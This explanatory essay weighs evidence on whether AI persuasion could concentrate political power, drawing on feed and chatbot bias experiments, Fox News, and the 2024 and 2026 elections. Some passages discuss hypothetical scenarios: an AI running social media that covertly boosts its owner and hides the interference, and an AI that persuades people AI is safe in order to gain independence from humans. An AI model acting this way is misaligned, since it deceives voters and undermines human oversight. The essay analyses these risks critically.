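The algorithm did not change which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that views on current issues may shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. But a feed can affect partisan feeling when someone selects posts for that purpose. Gauthier and colleagues cite another team that changed how participants felt about the two parties by using a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in their X feeds.

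These experiments each changed only some users' feeds. If a company changed every feed at once, users would also influence one another, and politicians and journalists would react to an apparent change in public opinion. The total effect might be larger than in the experiments, or smaller if opponents noticed and mobilised.

### Chatbots and writing assistants

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues asked 299 American Republicans and Democrats to use a chatbot that was secretly liberal, conservative or neutral. In the first task, participants learned about obscure issues, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. They mostly used the chatbot to look things up. Four-fifths of the first messages asked what the topic was, and common follow-ups asked for pros and cons. Only about 6% of participants wanted the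 chatbot's opinion.

Opinions generally moved towards the chatbot's side, even when it disagreed with the person's party. The conservative chatbot lowered both Democrats' and Republicans' support for issues that liberals usually favour. The liberal chatbot did not raise support for them more than the neutral one did, because the neutral one also moved both parties in a liberal direction. This makes it harder to measure bias against a neutral standard, since the standard can be slanted too.

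In the second task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money among four services. After talking with the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave 5.5 more to veterans. After talking with the liberal one, Republicans cut public safety by 6.6 and gave education 5.0 more. Nearly half of the participants asked for the chatbot's opinion, so this task probably involved more ordinary persuasion than the first. Recognising the bias did not reduce its effect in either task, though people who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less.

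The slant in these chatbots was deliberate. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found that ordinary discussion with a chatbot did not move people towards the chatbot's own leanings. Accidental bias in today's models is therefore probably less dangerous than an owner who deliberately exploits them.

A writing assistant can influence people even when they haven't asked it for information. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help. For the others, GPT-3 offered to continue the text whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second, and its suggestions always favoured one side. The suggestions changed what people wrote, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Jakesch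 and colleagues call this "latent persuasion", because the suggestions make one view easier to express than another. They add that a model might do this by accident.

Cornell's *AI assistants can sway writers' attitudes, even when they're watching for bias* (2026) summarises a study in which Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested the idea again with more than 2,500 people and more divisive subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Views again moved towards the assistant's side. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that they moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and that they moved even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions.

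The Cornell study also tested open persuasion, which bears directly on the ceiling argument. Participants who read a list of AI-written arguments for a position, instead of seeing suggestions, shifted their views less than those who saw suggestions favoring the same position while forming their own views.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that writers normally search their memory for something to say, but with an opinionated assistant they tend to assess and develop the ideas it presents. If so, the assistant controls which ideas writers consider, while writers remember evaluating those ideas themselves.

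### The arrival of Fox News

The longest experience of slanted information comes from broadcasting. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan studied the spread of Fox News, which had reached the cable systems of about a fifth of American towns by November 2000. Once they had accounted for other differences between the towns, which ones had Fox by then depended largely on chance, so they could treat its arrival almost as an experiment. Across 9,256 towns, they found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 in towns with Fox than in towns without it. They estimated that the channel had persuaded 3% to 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they measured the audience.

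This evidence has two advantages over the feed experiments. It concerns real votes, and whole towns received the channel, so the result includes any effect that viewers had on their neighbours. But Fox presenters make arguments as well as choosing what to cover, so the estimate combines the effects of persuasion and information control. Broockman and Kalla's experiment, in which Fox viewers switched to CNN for a month, suggests that selective coverage was an important part of the combined effect.

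An effect of half a percentage point would not change the result of most elections, but it would change a few. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million, a margin of about 0.01 percentage points.

### The TikTok objection

In Alex Kastner's story about an AI company's chief executive, Agent-5 runs the algorithms of most social media sites, or writes the code behind them. It slightly promotes flattering stories about the chief executive and demotes the rest. One commenter compared this kind of influence to TikTok's, and doubted that the app could ever have put a strongly pro-Beijing candidate in power. Many groups push hard for their own candidates, so a large shift would take forceful action that the losers would notice. An AI could then try to discredit its accusers, but it would be committing an obvious offence and covering it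 up, rather than nudging people unnoticed.

The evidence suggests that a slanted news feed is unlikely to cause large shifts in votes. Suppose 12% of voters get news from an app, and a slanted feed moves 5% of them from one candidate to the other. The gap between the candidates changes by 1.2 points, about as much as Fox News could achieve in the towns it reached. That would decide a close race, but it would not change the result when one candidate is far ahead. On X, seven weeks of a feed that favoured conservative posts did not change which party people supported.

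Kastner stresses the chief executive's head start, but in the story Agent-5 also has a wider reach than TikTok, because it is behind most social media apps and TikTok is only one. No company has had that much control over social media. The story explains how an AI that already ran most of the internet could keep power, but much less of it explains how an AI would get that far.

People who notice a slant are often still influenced by it. In one of the 2015 search experiments, the 8.6% of participants who recognised the bias shifted further than those who didn't. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some writers about an AI assistant's bias before they used it and others afterwards, and neither warning reduced its influence.

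Some warnings about bias reduce its influence. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, ran experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. Biased rankings shifted voting preferences by 39.0% without a warning, by 22.1% when an alert told people that the ranking was biased, and by 13.8% when the alert gave more detail. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which ChatGPT became less persuasive after people read that it was politically biased. Some of the warnings said that it favored the opposing party. Detailed warnings at the moment of use seem to help most, but the company that controls the ranking would have to display them.

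Journalists, rivals and regulators might notice when a platform skews what people see, but proving it takes time. Gauthier and colleagues collected their data in the summer of 2023 and published in February 2026, more than a year after the 2024 presidential election. Epstein and Li point out that search results disappear after they are shown, so nobody can reconstruct what voters saw unless someone recorded it. A personalised feed is also harder to check than a partisan newspaper, because there is no public copy that anyone can read.

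The TikTok objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that control of one platform could put a chosen outsider in power. It is much less reassuring about a company or AI system that tried to shift each election by only a point or two. Such an operator could probably go years without anyone proving the interference, and could benefit from repeating it many times.

### Concentrated power as an old problem

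Narayanan and Kapoor can accept most of this. Newspaper owners and state broadcasters filtered the news long before AI, and their Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists the concentration of power and the decline of the free press among its large-scale risks. In their view, the danger is an owner with too much control over what people see, and the remedies are those societies have used against such owners before.

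They group these remedies under "resilience", a society's capacity to absorb shocks without losing its essential functions. They would protect the free press, require more transparency from AI developers, encourage competition through openly released models, and divide oversight among several regulators. They oppose policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few companies, because a fault in one company's system, such as a slant, would then affect everyone who depends on it.

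If people get their information from many independent sources, no single source can mislead most of them, whether its slant comes from an owner, a government or the AI itself. Some of the forecasters' preferred safeguards would concentrate AI in fewer hands. A few closely supervised laboratories may be easier to control, but people would have fewer sources to compare. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that open release also carries a risk, because it could make a superintelligent system harder to contain.

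Control over the information people see can be an old problem and still be unsolved. Epstein and Li write that one search engine handles about 92% of searches outside mainland China, even though anyone has been able to build a rival for decades. A campaign can answer an opponent's advert with its own, but it cannot buy its own ranking on the dominant search engine. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulators have been slow to act on social media. They contrast it with transport, where investigators can usually trace a crash to its cause and regulators have had a century to develop standards.

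Decentralisation also works only if the sources differ. Ten news apps built on the same model could all miss the same facts, just as advisers who all rely on one AI summary could. A regulator who only counted the companies would see healthy competition and miss this problem.

Chatbots are easier to audit than personalised feeds. Inspectors can question a chatbot thousands of times, but to check a feed they need access to what real users see, and Gauthier and colleagues got it only by paying volunteers to install a browser extension. Researchers would find slants much sooner if platforms had to keep records of what they showed people and let outsiders examine samples.

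### Whether persuasive skill matters

Persuasive skill contributed little to most of these effects. In the search experiments, ordinary web pages changed people's minds, and the search engine only ranked them. On X, other users wrote the posts. The AI in the number-guessing game gave people three numbers at a time and misled them by choosing which three. All these results would hold even if no AI could ever out-argue a trained human.

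Filtering information has little effect on people whose views are settled or who get most of their information elsewhere. A filter that avoids lying also needs enough true material to support its side. The ceiling argument does not address these limits. They are tight for an app that a voter opens twice a week to read about a president they have disliked for years, and much looser for an assistant that someone consults about an unfamiliar medical treatment or a new law.

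Skill still has some effect, because a chatbot that answers questions both selects and presents facts. The AI systems that beat the elite debaters did so largely by supplying more facts, and a better system might also choose them more cleverly or hide its omissions better. But human editors are good at this too. The larger difference is that an editor chooses one front page for all of a newspaper's readers, while a company with a billion users can have AI choose a different one for each of them.

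Self-interest gives people almost no protection here, because a voter who has read only about the benefits of a tax change may support it even if it will cost them money. For this form of persuasion, Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on whether the press, regulators and competing sources can stop any one filter from controlling most of what people see.

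## Competition, resistance and adaptation

People who try to influence others usually meet opposition. A company that slants its feed has competitors, a campaign that sends chatbots to voters faces another campaign, and a reader who feels misled can stop reading. This is the strongest general objection to concerns about all four channels. It does not depend on the ceiling argument, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong about how persuasive AI can become and still be right that nobody will gain much power from AI persuasion.

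Rival persuaders can cancel each other out, audiences can learn to distrust or ignore a source, and institutions can adapt by passing laws, changing company policies or building tools that detect manipulation. A rival campaign may answer an advert within hours, while a legislature may take years to pass a law.

### The efficient market for power

*slightly super persuasion will do* gives the broadest version of the objection, which it attributes to a friend of the author. Economists call a market efficient when prices already reflect what traders know, so nobody can easily profit from public information. The friend thinks power works in much the same way. If an easy trick gave people lasting control over others, somebody would already have used it and everyone else would have learned to counter it. A hacker who finds a software flaw can take over a computer in a moment because the software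 doesn't react, but people notice when something strange is happening, even if they can't explain it, and they push back.

The author replies that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon seized power anyway. A critic could object that these men still had to work with other powerful people, but the author thinks this matters little because twentieth-century dictators had enough control to build the weapons they wanted, including Stalin's atomic bomb. The author also expects an AI to find similar openings, because a determined group can destabilise a stable society and AI will probably cause crises itself, such as mass unemployment. The author grants that something like an efficient market for power has existed, but thinks it has failed when political geniuses acted in troubled times.

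In the same examples, effective opposition eventually came from abroad, when foreign armies removed both Napoleon and Hitler after years of war. A dictator in one country has rivals outside it, but an AI system that people everywhere relied on might not, so history could lead us to overestimate how well competition would limit such a system's power.

One commenter on the post expected AI to spread power more evenly, because if it made everyone a good persuader, more people would compete for influence and each would win less of it. Another replied that the small group that owns the expensive machines that run AI could keep the advantage for itself. Hackenburg and colleagues write that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents, or could strengthen whoever can afford the best systems.

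### When rivals cancel each other out

Suppose two campaigns, A and B, can each move any voter they talk to 5 points toward its side, on a scale from 0 (fully for B) to 100 (fully for A). Half the voters start at 40 and half at 60. If both campaigns talk to every voter, the two shifts cancel and each voter ends where they began.

If each campaign talks only to voters who already lean its way, the average stays at 50, but the two halves of the electorate move from 40 and 60 to 35 and 65, widening the gap between them from 20 points to 30. A pollster who tracked only the average would conclude that neither campaign had any effect.

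Equal effort by both sides can also change who wins. Suppose party A has 49% support in one constituency and 60% in another of the same size. A's campaign gains 2 points in the first, while party B's gains 2 points in the second. A's overall support is still 54.5%, but A now wins both seats instead of one.

Real campaigns seem either to cancel out much of each other's effect or to have little effect to begin with. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025, Knight First Amendment Institute) cites Kalla and Broockman's analysis of 40 field experiments on American general elections. On average, campaign contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate people chose, and nine further experiments gave the same result. In another study, Aggarwal and colleagues showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 adverts each over eight months, which changed turnout only slightly.

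These results suggest that sending more messages is unlikely to win an election when voters are already hearing from both sides. They do not show what would happen if one side stopped sending messages.

Simon and Altay also cite an experiment in which researchers removed political adverts from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. This did not change how popular the candidates were with those people. Powerful adverts would give the same result if the two sides' adverts cancelled out. But turnout and polarisation did not change either, and cancelling out is a less likely explanation for that, so the adverts were probably weak.

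### When cancelling fails

Rival campaigns cancel each other out only if they are roughly equal. In the expert-persuader study, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group. A campaign with AI persuaders would therefore have an edge over one that relied on human skill, although the AI's lead in the study had shrunk to 1.5 points five to ten months later. Unequal reach could matter more. If one campaign contacts ten times as many people as an equally skilled rival, the rival cancels only a tenth of its influence.

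Equal access to AI doesn't guarantee fair competition if every campaign uses the same supplier. Suppose two campaigns use the same company's AI, which moves voters by 5 points for one campaign and 4.5 for the other. Each campaign sees only its own results, so neither can tell that the company, or a bias left over from training, has given one of them a half-point advantage. Campaigns could protect themselves by testing several companies' models, as long as those models don't all share the bias.

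Campaigns have also begun to compete over chatbots' answers. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) describes a platform from the left-wing group Run for Something that tracks how language models describe candidates and recommends ways to change those descriptions. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation has studied which sources the models cite most. This is ordinary counter-persuasion aimed at a new target. If both sides are equally good at it, the answers may stay balanced, but the company that runs the chatbot decides how much either side can influence them.

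A campaign can answer its opponent's television advert because it can see it, but it can't see what a chatbot tells a voter in private or which stories a feed leaves out. The voter may not alert anyone either. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their conversation partner had "lied or made things up", the answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

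A persuader with a new technique can keep gaining support until others respond, so the speed of their response matters. If the technique wins half a point of support a week, the lead is one point if rivals copy it after two weeks and six points if they take twelve. Rival campaigns can copy most AI techniques quickly because they can rent the same models. Courts, legislatures and schools are much slower, and may not agree that there is a problem until after an election.

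A late response can still work if the people who were persuaded keep the power to act when they change their minds. One commenter on *slightly super persuasion will do* asked what a very persuasive AI could do with its influence if it still needed humans to run the economy. Another answered that it would convince everyone that AI was safe and speed up the deployment of robots that could take over the work. After that, people could change their minds but couldn't do much about it. The scenario is speculative, but competition is least able to correct this kind of influence.

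### Elections in 2024 and 2026

The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI changed the result of any election in 2024, when nearly half the world's population had a chance to vote within about a year. Many people had expected AI to disrupt these elections. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, called deepfakes of politicians "an atomic bomb" that could change voters' preferences, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. Deepfakes are realistic AI-generated images, recordings or videos of events that never happened. Some did appear, including calls to up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting.

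Simon and Altay similarly argue that politicians' willingness to lie and break norms did far more damage than AI. Making false stories was already cheap, and the people who wanted them already had plenty, so a larger supply changed little. A crude fake also works nearly as well as a polished one if it tells people what they want to hear. Campaigns mostly used AI for routine jobs such as drafting emails, partly because few staff knew how to do more with it.

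Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI manipulation of elections has not materialised, which fits these findings. They also point out that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts about AI technology proved remarkably accurate but his forecasts about its social effects did not, as he has conceded. This is a fair reason to be cautious about the social predictions in any scenario, including theirs.

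The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* includes some that were not attempts to deceive. For instance, a candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to read out messages he had typed.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a larger test. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had counted at least 164 adverts made or enhanced with AI by early September. Spending on promoting such adverts eventually reached $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced 90% of the adverts.

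Republicans used AI far more than Democrats in the 2026 US midterms. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that they suffered heavy losses "up and down the ballot", and that their strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (Reuters, 2026) describes a Republican advert with a fabricated video of him calling radicalised white men the country's greatest terrorist threat.

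### What the lack of visible effects shows

Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, so his victory does not show that they lost him no votes. The national result is just as hard to interpret, because many things besides adverts decide a midterm election, and $187 million is only about 1% of the more than $15 billion that Simon and Altay say was spent on the 2024 elections.

The adverts may have been aimed at existing supporters rather than undecided voters. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that such adverts are mostly meant to spread among online influencers who already like the candidate, which can raise money without winning votes.

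Small effects of AI persuasion would go undetected. DellaVigna and Kaplan needed data from thousands of towns to detect the effect of Fox News, and nobody has comparable data on places that AI did and didn't reach.

Chatbots in particular had little chance to change the result. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the midterms. Suppose that every one of those chatbots had favoured the same party, shifted its users' support by 3 points and kept 40% of that effect until polling day. Support across the electorate would have moved by

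0.08 × 3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.1 points

AI search summaries reach more people. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, reported by Xinhua, about two in five voters said they had received election details from one. Under the same assumptions, which are generous for a summary that people only glance at, the shift would have been about half a point. Even a deliberate, coordinated slant across all these products could have gone unnoticed on election night.

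The record therefore suggests that AI cannot swing elections by ten points, because observers would almost certainly have noticed by now. If it could swing them by half a point, though, the results would look much as they do. The record also mostly covers adverts, fake images and mass messages, so it provides very little evidence about AI companions or officials who take advice from AI.

An absence of visible effects isn't evidence for or against skilful AI manipulation. Forecasters could argue that such manipulation would leave no visible effects, as in Kastner's story, but an AI that did nothing would leave none either.

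### Whether people learn to resist

Simon and Altay argue that people are much less gullible than the public debate assumes. They cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at telling true news from false and that their usual mistake is to doubt true news. Repetition can backfire when people dislike the speaker. Hearing Donald Trump's false statements repeatedly made Republicans believe them more and Democrats believe them less. People also become more sceptical of adverts as they see more of them. They stop following their party's line when it conflicts too strongly with their self-interest, which supports the reasoning behind Narayanan and Kapoor's self-interest condition.

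This seems to conflict with the expert-persuader study, in which participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, but the tasks differ. Someone judging a news story has time to think about one claim, often from a familiar source. Participants in the AI conversations were given about 37 claims in 15 minutes by a partner they knew nothing about. The resistance people have learned from adverts and headlines may not transfer to a fast conversation with a knowledgeable partner.

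Labels that identify AI-made messages seem to do little. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study by Gallegos and colleagues in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. Labels on political adverts might instead hurt the candidates who run them, according to Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), and that would discourage their use. The wording also matters. People who saw Michigan's label, which says that an advert has been "manipulated", generally suspected video editing rather than AI.

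Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no label disclosing the use of AI.

In some experiments, warnings of bias have worked better than labels saying that AI wrote a message, perhaps because bias, unlike machine authorship, is a reason to doubt an argument. But warnings did not work for writers who used a slanted autocomplete tool, so they may help mainly when people can see a separate message and decide how far to trust it.

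AI can also correct false beliefs. Simon and Altay describe research by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with a language model reduced belief in false conspiracy theories, but not in real conspiracies such as MK Ultra, a covert CIA programme. They took this as an early sign that models persuade by giving facts, which would put liars at a disadvantage. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite later work led by Costello as showing that AI can persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs as well as to reject them.

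The direction a chatbot pushes therefore depends on who sets its goal, and the current defaults are fairly good. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that popular chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracies in tests by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute in New York. But most of them could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the fakes themselves. Bode and Groome report a separate audit in which most answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate 92% to 95% of the time, though accuracy was lower in Spanish.

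Someone who halves their trust in everything they read is half as easy to mislead but also learns half as much from accurate reports. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, Walker (2026) reports that experts worry voters will begin to doubt what is real. A politician caught on a genuine recording could then call it a fake. Such doubt would also serve an operator who wanted only to stop the public from agreeing on anything.

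### Laws and company policies

Bode and Groome note that the United States has no federal law on AI in elections. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that 16 states passed legislation for the 2024 campaign. By the end of 2025, 26 states had laws on political deepfakes, according to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). The rules vary widely. Florida requires a label on every AI-generated political advert, while Michigan requires one only on deceptive adverts.

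These laws give opponents grounds to complain when they find a fake, but they don't address a chatbot that argues privately for one side or a feed that leaves out a story.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers harm to other people as well as to the person influenced, so it includes cases that the self-interest condition leaves out. It will be hard to enforce against subtle influence. For example, a regulator who suspected an assistant of omitting half the evidence on a tax change would have to prove both the technique and the harm.

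AI companies set limits of their own and can change them. OpenAI's first framework for managing catastrophic risks, published in 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. The company dropped persuasion from the list in April 2025 and said it would handle the risk through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Xinhua reports that AI companies also spent millions of dollars before the midterms lobbying against legislation they disliked.

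Investigations do catch some people who misuse AI. Ahmed describes how OpenAI stopped an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 false news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Editors at some legitimate outlets had failed to spot that the stories were false and published them before OpenAI intervened.

OpenAI could find the operation because the operatives used its product. If they had run an openly released model on their own computers, no AI company would have had their conversations to examine. Releasing models openly, as Narayanan and Kapoor favour, therefore makes this kind of policing harder.
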